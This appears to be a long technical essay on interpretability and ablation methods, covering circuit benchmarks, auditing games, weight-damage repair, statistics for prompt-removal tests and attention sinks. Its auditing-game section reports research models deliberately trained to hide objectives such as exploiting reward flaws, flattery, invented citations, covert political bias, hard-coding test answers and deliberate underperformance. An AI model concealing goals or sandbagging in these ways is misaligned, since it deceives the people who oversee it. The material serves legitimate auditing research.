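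Compiled weights are unusually easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the original program from the weights. More than 30% of its outputs matched that program exactly, and more than 70% did the same job. Later versions of the compiler are also unlikely to be able to produce a full language model, since nobody can write one out as a readable program.

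*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to implement a known program, which makes their weights more like those of an ordinary network. The training rewards a network for giving correct answers and for changing its answer as the program would after the swaps used in causal abstraction. It also discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. An earlier version of the procedure lacked this last requirement and failed to produce the intended circuits.

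Because the true circuit is known, researchers can count how many of its connections a method finds and how many others it wrongly includes. One of the methods they compared, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. This is slow in a large network, so attribution patching estimates the effect of each swap from a slope instead:

estimated effect = (partner's output − present output) × slope of B

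Suppose B is 0 when a component's output c is at most 2, and c − 2 when c is higher. Swapping an output of 3 for the partner's 1 lowers B from 1 to 0. The slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −2, twice the true change. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope between 3 and 1, which gives 0.5 and the correct answer of −1. On the 86 networks, ACDC was much better than an older family of methods that learn which parts to switch off, but statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients. The second result is useful when testing every connection separately is impractical.

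### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most methods are meant for real language models, whose circuits nobody designed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. Its scores depend on how a network behaves under intervention, so it can include models whose true circuit is unknown.

One half of the benchmark concerns circuits. Each method ranks the model's components or connections by importance. The scorers then keep only the highest-ranked ones, at several circuit sizes, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. The score is the area under the curve of remaining behaviour against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce the behaviour. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the network's parts did best.

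The other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit to carry in an addition. The method gives a location and a way of reading the quantity there. The scorers then change the quantity at that location and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the model's activations along which swapping values between inputs has the predicted effect. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

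The method that scored best in this second half of the benchmark, like causal abstraction, needs a hypothesis to start from. The benchmark supplies one, so we learn little from the ranking about how to find it. The ranking is also not settled. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants improved the circuit scores by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. They improved the scores in the second half substantially by replacing linear directions with nonlinear functions.

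### Auditing games

An auditing game tests the whole investigation. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) traces its work to Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In that paper, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it.

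Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. The result also depends on what is hidden in the model. In another game from 2025, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each copy in one of two ways to make it less likely to admit the behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

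The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one other tool in most runs. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each result below comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
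| Scaffolded prefilling (another model writes openings that the target has to continue) | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling (the target writes the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion (the target continues plain text, with no chat format) | 58.0% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that an auxiliary model produced many varied inputs and the agent received all the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

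Whether tools that read or change activations work better than plain questioning depends on how the model was trained. For models trained on documents and with the milder training against confession, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. For models trained on conversations, the rates were 34.4% and 33.5%, practically no difference. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even on the easiest models, they did worse than the best scaffolded questioning.

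Tools that read activations helped a lot in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one set of runs, the agent found this behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. It found it 15 times with scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't read activations. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No activation tool helped there, but when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

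The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

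Auditors may sometimes fail in such games because the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the method under test worked on all of them, but choosing models with a strong behaviour also makes the test easier.

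### One damaged matrix and 19 bystanders

In auditing games, investigators try to find out what a model does, whereas an engineer planning a removal usually wants to know what one component does. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the engineer's problem in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. In a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, they overwrote eight neighbouring rows of the output matrix of the MLP in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. On 200 mathematics problems, the intact model got 58.5% right and the damaged copy got none.

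They then asked the intact model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. The model could read the copy's weights, write new values, and run the copy on practice problems up to 20 times, but couldn't train it. It divided the largest weight in each matrix it examined by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for any other, and the model correctly identified the damaged matrix.

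It also concluded, wrongly, that the corruption was widespread. Its repair capped extreme weights in the matrix it had named and in 19 others from layers 0 to 10, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems. Taken alone, this result doesn't show which of the 20 changes mattered. Fan and colleagues therefore applied the two parts of the repair separately:

| | Named matrix left damaged | Named matrix capped |
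|---|---|---|
| Other 19 left alone | 0% | 55.0% |
| Other 19 capped | 0.5% | 33.0% |

A bystander here is a component that someone changes along with the cause, although changing it does nothing to fix the fault. Capping the named matrix was enough to repair the copy, and without that change the copy solved one problem in 200. The results in the table rule out two other explanations. If the fault had been spread over all 20 matrices, capping the named one alone should have repaired little. If two separate faults had each been serious enough to break the copy, neither part of the repair would have worked alone.

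It also shows that the other 19 changes did harm. Adding them to the successful one produced 44 fewer correct answers out of 200. The model's own tests couldn't reveal this because they compared the whole repair with the broken copy, which scored zero, so even a poor repair looked good. Similarly, if an engineer deletes 20 lines from a prompt at once and the service improves, one deletion may have helped while the other 19 did damage. Deleting only the suspected line, and then only the other 19, would show this.

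The experiment located a fault but didn't show what the eight rows normally do. The repaired rows are almost unrelated to the originals (cosine similarity 0.002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Yet the copy with only the named matrix capped did almost as well as the intact model. It failed 22 problems that the intact model solved and solved 15 that the intact model failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

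So the copy apparently failed almost entirely because of what the noise added, rather than what it erased. Before the main experiment, Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise in the same rows. Noise at 60 times the normal spread erased the original values just as thoroughly, but the model still got 66.7% of some easier problems right, compared with 69.8% when intact. In ablation terms, most of the damage was spoofing. Someone who had used the strongest noise as an ablation would have concluded that these rows were indispensable, although the model can apparently do mathematics about as well without their contents.

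Smaller models from the same family failed at the repair even when they had the evidence. The 9B model's code printed the spread of every MLP output matrix, and the damaged matrix had a spread about eight times that of any other. The model didn't comment on this difference and went on adding noise elsewhere, much like the agent that overlooked the programming features.

Fan and colleagues defend planting damage by arguing that when no repair works on a natural failure, nobody can tell whether the investigator lacked competence or the failure had no cause in the weights that an edit could remove. With planted damage, such a cause is known to exist. This is a good argument for using planted damage to test repair. But the fault in this case was extreme enough to find by sorting a list, and most components that puzzle engineers have ordinary weights.

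### From planted functions to natural ones

Planted functions may be easier to find than natural ones. Compiled programs are simpler than what a language model learns, and each of the 86 trained networks has one circuit, whereas a language model has very many that share the same parts. Planted habits are also more localised. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, and acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually. People who plant a behaviour also usually make sure that something triggers it, whereas a natural function may matter on one request in a million.

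The best evidence that this matters comes from the prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, in which tools for reading activations didn't help. The researchers had chosen these tools (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) because all three had worked in auditing games. Their explanation is that a planted habit looks out of place. If the planted habit is keeping a word secret, the word is active in contexts that never mention it, so an auditor only has to look for a word that doesn't fit the context.

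Natural behaviours rarely come with such a clue. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names were visible in the prompt, so an auditor would learn nothing new by finding them in the activations. The auditor needs to find the connection between the names and the mistake. The natural language autoencoder stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

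They also re-examined the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used these autoencoders to explain strange behaviour, including the English question that got a Russian answer. In each case, another model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the autoencoders were needed, although there were only four cases, and a cause is easier to guess when someone has already selected the behaviour as interesting.

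*InterpBench* defends its networks as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network with a single function won't find one in a large model. On this view, failing the test is informative even though passing it proves little. The argument works only if a planted function is easier to find than a natural one in every way that matters to the method.

Planting a behaviour in a model can damage the rest of the model, and the damage can interfere with the method being tested (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026, *How to train your model organism*). The models in one released set learned hidden rules, such as when to buy a car, by training on one-word yes-or-no answers. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the models with a gentler procedure. The logit lens, which applies the final projection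 to activations from a middle layer, tended to get better at recovering the rule where retraining had most improved a model's general abilities. An auditor who failed on the original models might therefore have failed because of side effects of the planting.

Making a test model more realistic doesn't always make the planted bias easier to detect. Wang and colleagues audited 163 versions of a Llama model with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models biased by race, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, the ones that had kept more of their conversational ability showed fewer signs (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they make it hard to correct for the artificiality of planted biases with a single rule.

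Their remedy is to check that a planted model still resembles the original in knowledge, conversation and reasoning, and to move its weights part of the way back if it doesn't:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

In one of their models, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at 0.6 and below it became too rare for the test. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing a tool on many kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind best imitates a natural problem, and distrusting a tool that works on only one. Karvonen and colleagues add that the tools are most useful where no other method can check them, so a test with known answers will always be a stand-in for the real task.

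These replies justify the tests, but a method that works on known components may still fail on the opaque one. An engineer can reduce this risk by planting functions in a copy of the system that contains the opaque component. For a prompt, this takes little work. The engineer adds a few lines with known effects, some obvious and some that matter only on rare requests, and asks a colleague who hasn't seen them to use the method to work out what each one does. For a learned component, the engineer can damage nearby weights at several strengths and find the slightest damage the method still detects. If the method overlooks a planted line that matters on one request in 1,000, finding no function in the opaque component is a poor reason to delete it.

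## Testing a removal on the running system

A blind test with planted lines shows what a method can find on a copy of the system when an engineer chooses the requests. Real users send requests that weren't selected for a test, and other programs may depend on the answers. A team can check a claim about a component's function against real use in six steps: trace who uses the component's output, weaken the component on a copy, run the changed system alongside the live one, release the change to a few users, hold it at that level for a while, and keep a way to undo it.

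For example, a shop's support agent might answer 100,000 requests a day. One of the 40 lines in its prompt is an instruction to begin every reply with the order number. Nobody remembers the reason for it, and the engineers suspect it is only a matter of style.

### Tracing, a copy and a shadow run

To trace the consumers, the engineers search the code for programs that read the agent's replies. They also check the access logs, because programs outside their own code may fetch the replies. The logs must go back far enough to include monthly and quarterly jobs. The engineers also check who uses the stored replies, since another team may be training on them. In this example, they find an archive program that files each reply under the number in its first line.

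Some consumers of an AI system's output are outside the company. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Paixão, Tavares and colleagues captured the instructions that 1,886 releases of five coding agents send to their models. Of the 493 Claude Code releases they captured, 492 included an instruction to add a line to commit messages naming Claude as co-author. The research dataset AIDev uses that line to identify Claude Code's work. If Anthropic deleted the instruction, its own coding tests would probably show no change, but AIDev would start to miss Claude's contributions. OpenCode, another of the five agents, dropped a similar instruction in August 2025.

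Tracing identifies the consumers but not how much the change would affect them. The engineers can estimate this by weakening or deleting the line in a copy of the system and running recorded requests through that copy. If the agent still puts the order number first in 70% of its replies, the archive program would misfile the other 30%.

In a shadow run, the changed system receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the live system's answers. This can reveal kinds of requests that were missing from the recorded set. For example, a few customers have two open orders, and without the line the agent sometimes tries to refund the wrong one. Language models often answer the same request differently, so the engineers should also run an unchanged copy in shadow. If the unchanged copy differs from the live system on 8% of requests and the changed copy differs on 9%, the removal may account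 for only about one percentage point of the difference.

The shadow copy must not issue real refunds, so its tools need stand-ins. These are hard to provide for an agent that takes many actions. The engineers can replay the results the live agent's tools returned, but only until the changed agent does something different. If a task takes 20 actions and the changed agent has a 5% chance of departing from the record at each one, only about 36% of replays will reach the end. A simulated shop could supply the missing results, but the simulation may be wrong about the unusual cases the engineers want to test.

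Conversations have the same problem, because the customer's next message responds to the answer the customer saw. So a shadow run can't show how the removal would affect what users do later.

### Releasing the change to a few users

Next the engineers release the change to perhaps 1% of customers. They should assign it by customer rather than by request, so that nobody gets both versions in one conversation. The agent now uses real tools, and people respond to its answers. The engineers might find that phone calls to the shop take longer because customers no longer read out the order number.

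A company can test a removal on its own staff first. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the team gives new features to Anthropic employees first and releases only those that enough employees keep using. But employees may use a product differently from customers, and staff use did not reveal the fault that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning in 2026.

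Holding the release at 1% gives slower effects time to appear. A customer may not notice a wrong refund until a bank statement arrives two weeks later, and a monthly job may not fail until its next run, weeks away. The hold should last longer than the slowest effect the team wants to rule out would take to appear. After its problems in April 2026, Anthropic promised such "soak periods", along with gradual rollouts, for any change that might make Claude less capable.

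A success rate can mislead during a long hold because users may change what they ask for. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of 800 easy requests and 40% of 200 hard ones, which is 80% overall. Removing a line cuts the agent's success on hard requests to 25%, and the overall rate falls to 77%. Customers then stop bringing half of their hard requests. The agent then succeeds on 745 of 900 requests, or 83%, so the service looks better than before the removal. The engineers can detect this by comparing the number of hard requests from these customers with the number from everyone else.

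The team can undo the removal with a switch that restores the old prompt at once. They should test the switch before the release, in case it doesn't work. If the failures stop when the team restores the line and start again when they remove it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The switch doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid or delete notes it saved while the line was missing.

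Claude Code has had one large removal that lasted only a day. Paixão and colleagues found that version 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for looking them up, which cut the first request to the model from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions. Claude Code's development history is private, so outsiders can't tell whether the removal did harm.

### How many requests and tasks a test needs

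The size of a test determines which failures it can find. If one request in 50,000 needs a component's function, the chance that n requests include at least one such case is

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/50,000) ≈ 150,000

A shadow run on all the shop's traffic would reach that number in a day and a half. A release to 1% of customers, at about 1,000 requests a day, would take 150 days. This is a strong reason to do the shadow run first, even though it can't show how customers react.

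If the agent goes wrong in only one in ten of the relevant cases when the line is missing, the engineers need about 1.5 million requests for the same chance of seeing a failure, and someone still has to recognise it. An engineer with a guess about what the component does can save much of this effort by searching old logs for requests where it would matter. The calculation also assumes that these requests arrive at random. If they come only in December, a test in June will miss them however many requests it covers.

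A common but small effect needs a different calculation. Suppose the engineers want to detect a fall in success from 80% to 77%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power). The number of tasks for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the engineers instead chose a sample just large enough for the expected fall to equal two standard errors, they would miss a real fall about half the time.

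The 2,900 tasks also have to be independent. Five requests from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information than five requests from different customers.

Paired tests need fewer tasks because both versions attempt the same ones. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are too hard for either, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, use McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks on which the versions differ:

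χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks that only the old version passes, and c the number that only the new one passes. Suppose the old version passes 480 of 600 tasks. The new version fails 30 of those but passes 12 others, for a total of 462, or 77%. Then χ² is 18²/42 = 7.7, well above the 3.84 needed for 5% significance. If the versions generally differ at these rates, about 600 tasks give 80% power. The more often the versions agree, the more pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 34% of tasks, and pairing would not reduce that number.

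### Deleting prompt lines one at a time

In a line-by-line ablation, engineers run the full prompt on a set of tasks, delete one line, run the same tasks again and restore the line before deleting the next. For the shop's prompt, this takes 40 changed versions. Testing each version on 600 paired tasks takes 24,000 runs, plus 600 for the full prompt.

Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which can help regardless of what the line said. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, includes a control for this. When the researchers deleted lines that looked like instructions from stored transcripts, agents succeeded in an average of 0.60 more of their four attempts at a task. Deleting the same number of other lines raised the average by 0.48. The researchers concluded that length was the problem. The 0.12 difference could be a small effect of content, but without the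 control they might have attributed the whole gain to removing instructions.

Deleting one line at a time misses lines that matter only together. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 80% of refund requests with lines A and B, with only A or with only B, but on 60% with neither. The interaction measures what the separate effects leave out:

interaction = (both − only A) − (only B − neither)

which is (80 − 80) − (80 − 60) = −20 points. The minus sign means that B is worth less when A is present.

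Jadhav and colleagues found that some parts of a prompt seemed useful or harmless when tested separately but not when combined. They gave older OpenAI models 164 programming problems with every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% with a bare prompt. Based on the separate effects of a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency, it should have solved 85.4% with all three, but it solved only 73.2%. A team that tested each addition separately would have kept all three, even though together they did no better than the bare prompt.

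The gap of 12.2 points is probably an overestimate. It is the largest gap among eight combinations, and the prediction adds three gains measured from the same baseline. If the baseline was two points too low by chance, the prediction would be four points too high. Two models from the later GPT-4.1 family showed no consistent loss of this kind, so the result is a reason to test combinations on the model in use.

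### Designs that remove several lines at once

A 40-line prompt has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of lines. Testing every pair with 600 tasks would take 468,000 runs, or $46,800 at ten cents a run. At 5% significance, about 39 pairs would appear to matter even if none did. *Arbiter* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI has a 245-line prompt, which has 29,890 pairs.

| Design for a 40-line prompt | Changed versions | What it measures |
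|---|---|---|
| Remove each line | 40 | Each line's effect with all the others present |
| Remove each pair | 780 | Harm from losing any two lines |
| Remove four lines at a time | 130 | The same, but follow-up tests have to find the pair responsible |
| Factorial design that separates lines and pairs | At least 821 | Average effect of every line and every pair |
| Try every combination | About 1.1 trillion | Every interaction |

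Removing four lines at once tests six pairs, so 130 versions can cover all 780 pairs. If one version fails, the engineers test its four lines and six pairs separately. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) gives a method for choosing such versions when perfect balance is impossible, and tries it on the components of a prompt for mathematics problems. A small test of this kind can leave many pairs untested. If a team has 15 prompt parts and uses three at a time, 21 prompts can contain at most 63 of the 105 pairs, though that may be enough to find useful single parts.

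A factorial design switches many lines on and off at once, so each run provides information about all of them. In a balanced design, where each line is present in half of the runs, about 5,900 runs would be enough to detect a three-point effect of any one of the 40 lines. Testing each line separately without pairing would take roughly 120,000. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single effect in the balanced design, or 23,500.

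However, a typical version in a factorial test is missing half the lines, so the test measures a line's effect in a prompt that nobody uses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an ablation result depends on the configuration used. For example, retrieved documents may help only when a summariser shortens them, and a design that often switches off the summariser would understate their value. After a factorial test, the engineers should therefore take the full prompt, delete the lines they have chosen, and test that exact version.

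Testing only a fraction of the combinations can also confuse one effect with another, which statisticians call aliasing. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations, and accepted that it couldn't distinguish some effects. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes a smaller design with three factors and four combinations, in which each factor's effect can't be separated from the interaction of the other two.

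Testing only some combinations of prompt lines can make a harmless line look harmful. Suppose lines A and B cover the same requirement and C does nothing. The engineers test four versions: all three lines, only A, only B and only C. Only the last fails, because it lacks both A and B. But one of the two versions with C fails and both versions without it pass, so C appears harmful. A "Resolution V" design avoids this by separating the effects of single lines from the effects of pairs, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains. For 40 lines, however, it needs at least 821 versions, because there are 40 single effects, 780 pair effects and an overall average to estimate.

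Grouping lines into blocks makes testing cheaper. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided an earlier Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and tested the 22 that could be removed without breaking tool calls or security rules. He removed them one at a time and then in combinations chosen to cover every pair. All his experiments together covered four models and four languages, took 19,118 calls and cost $68.95. Testing was cheap partly because each probe was short and had only three trials. He did not test the other 34 blocks, which include the most dangerous to remove, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

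### When the model changes

A new model can change how well the system works both with a prompt line and without it. Suppose an old model checks the order number in 95% of cases with a reminder and 60% without it, and a new model checks it in 96% with the reminder and 97% without it. The reminder raises the rate by 35 percentage points on the old model but lowers it by one point on the new model.

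Mason's results vary with the model and the language. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully followed a rule about saving code changes and Gemini Flash 2.0 didn't follow it at all, but in Mandarin the results were reversed. On Haiku, removing the block that forbids time estimates lowered average compliance with the prompt, scored from 0 to 1, by 0.140 in English but raised it by 0.078 in Spanish. The exact sizes are uncertain because each probe had only three trials and the model judged its own answers on some probes. The scores also don't measure whether following the instructions helps the user.

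Anthropic describes the same kind of change in a harness for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, so the harness periodically started a fresh agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the resets. When the engineer tried to cut the rest of the harness back radically, it performed worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the system no longer needed to divide the work into short stages. A separate agent that checked the results became unnecessary for easier tasks but still found faults in harder ones.

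This evidence comes from a few long runs that one engineer judged, including a run of about four hours that cost $124. It illustrates how a component can lose its function but doesn't measure how often that happens. An operator who returns to an older model may also need the old components again. A team should therefore record which model each removal test used and repeat the test when the model changes.

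### The 80% cut to Claude Code's system prompt

The largest published removal of this kind is Anthropic's. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

Anthropic's explanation is that the old prompt constrained the newer models too much. Earlier models wrote many incorrect code comments, so the prompt told them to write none by default, even though some users wanted comments. The new version tells the model to match the surrounding code. Other lines conflicted with users' requests or with instructions elsewhere in the context. Examples of tool use, which had helped older models, made newer ones less likely to try other approaches.

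The 80% cut to the system prompt doesn't mean that the model receives 80% fewer instructions, because Anthropic moved some of the instructions elsewhere. It put guidance on code review and verification into skills, which are packaged instructions that the model loads when needed, and put instructions about tools into the tools' own descriptions. In the latest release that Paixão and colleagues captured, from August 2026, the system prompt made up 13% of the characters in the first request and tool definitions made up 77%. One tool's description was about twice as long as the system prompt.

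In Willison's interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described some precautions the team took. Each model now has its own prompt, and older models keep the full one. A designated owner must also approve changes to the prompt. Asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team has a large set of coding evaluations and a growing set of tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping halfway to ask whether to continue.

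The evidence for the claim of no measurable loss is weak, because Anthropic published no scores, number of tasks or margin of error with it. A test on 500 paired tasks like those in the earlier calculation would miss a two-point loss more than half the time. Anthropic says some of the old constraints were there to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If such accidents returned at a rate of one in 50,000 requests, a coding evaluation could miss them. The claim is plausible for ordinary coding, but it doesn't show that every safeguard in the old prompt had become unnecessary.

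OpenAI has reported a similar result. According to its GPT-5.6 guide, which Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI, like Anthropic, was describing its own product, but its report makes it more likely that Anthropic's experience was not peculiar to Claude. Neither result shows that every deleted line was useless, because the benefit of a much shorter prompt could outweigh the loss of a few useful lines.

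Smaller removals are sometimes easier to explain. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of the prompt and found that it had shrunk from 188 lines to 169. Some quick fixes for the previous model's faults were gone, apparently because the new model no longer needed them, though that is an outsider's inference. Willison describes a line in Claude's chat prompt that kept an earlier model from denying that Donald Trump was president. Anthropic removed it for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. An engineer can check that removal by asking the new model who the president is, but it would take more than one question to check whether a rule against deleting files is safe to remove.

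## A case followed from discovery to explanation: attention sinks, massive activations and super weights

While a language model generates text, the serving software stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token at each layer. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information it passes on. This store grows with the text, so an operator may save memory by keeping only the vectors for the most recent tokens. After thousands of tokens, few people would expect the next token to depend on the first.

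*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaMA2-13B predicted text much worse when the first few tokens were dropped from its cache. When the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first tokens, which the paper calls attention sinks. The meaning of these tokens can't be the reason, because sinks appeared even in sequences of random tokens, in earlier work cited in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

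The arithmetic of attention shows how deleting one token can do so much damage. A head gives each token j a score s_j, which measures how well the token's key matches a query vector from the current token. Softmax, the same calculation that turns logits into probabilities, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

If the first token scores 6 before the softmax and each of 100 other tokens scores 0, the first token gets 80% of the attention and the others share 20%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds little to the residual stream. Without the first token, the other 100 share all of the attention, so the head adds five times as much. This happens in every head that relied on the sink, and training did not prepare the later layers for it.

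An operator could fix the fault immediately by keeping four tokens, without knowing why the model needed them. Researchers have since studied the reason for three years and still disagree about part of it.

### From one weight to attention on the first token

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are between a thousand and a million times as large. Massive activations occur at the first token and sometimes at punctuation, always in the same few dimensions, and their values hardly vary with the text.

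Zeroing these entries in a single layer ruins many models' performance. Mean ablation would probably miss this dependence, because the entries are nearly constant and replacing them with their mean barely changes them.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such activations to single weights. In Llama-7B, setting one weight to zero left the model unable to write coherent text. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, harmed it only slightly. The researchers found this super weight by running one prompt and looking for spikes in the input and output of the matrix that maps an MLP's neurons to the residual stream. The input spike identifies a neuron, the output spike identifies a dimension of the residual stream, and the super weight is the weight that connects the two.

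In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 in the second layer to dimension 2533. Li and colleagues traced the signal through this model. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas each later token averages over several. Averaging evens out differences (the average of 16 independent numbers has a quarter of the spread of one), so the first token's vector stands out. Neuron 7890 has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly to the first token but hardly at all to the others. Most of its output weights are close to zero, so its huge activation goes almost entirely into a few dimensions, including 2533.

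Before the next layer's heads use the vector, the model normalises it by dividing it by its root mean square, which leaves nearly all the other entries close to zero. For an invented vector with four entries, (1000, 1, −1, 2), the root mean square is about 500, so the result is (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004). A different text might give (1000, −2, 1, 1), which becomes (2, −0.004, 0.002, 0.002). These results are almost identical, so the first token has nearly the same key whatever the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the entry in dimension 2533 was still about 260 times the average entry after normalisation. In many heads, the queries of almost all later tokens match this fixed key, so the first token becomes a sink.

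Other evidence supports this chain. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) ranked neurons by their activation on the start-of-text marker. In LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, the top neuron was the one that the published super weight connects to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the last link directly in Llama-3-8B by preventing the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token. The massive activation did not form, and no heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, compared with 85–100% of heads normally.

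Large models depend on the same few weights. Oh and colleagues zeroed the input weights of the five most active neurons in one early layer. In Llama-3-8B, these are about 0.0005% of the model's weights. Zeroing them raised the average perplexity on three datasets from 8.22 to 122.74, while zeroing all the other input weights in that layer instead raised it only to 20.95. In Llama-3.1-405B, zeroing the five neurons' input weights raised perplexity from 3.61 to about 1,135. Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral sends the opening marker almost exclusively to one expert in the layer where its massive activations arise, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in many open models.

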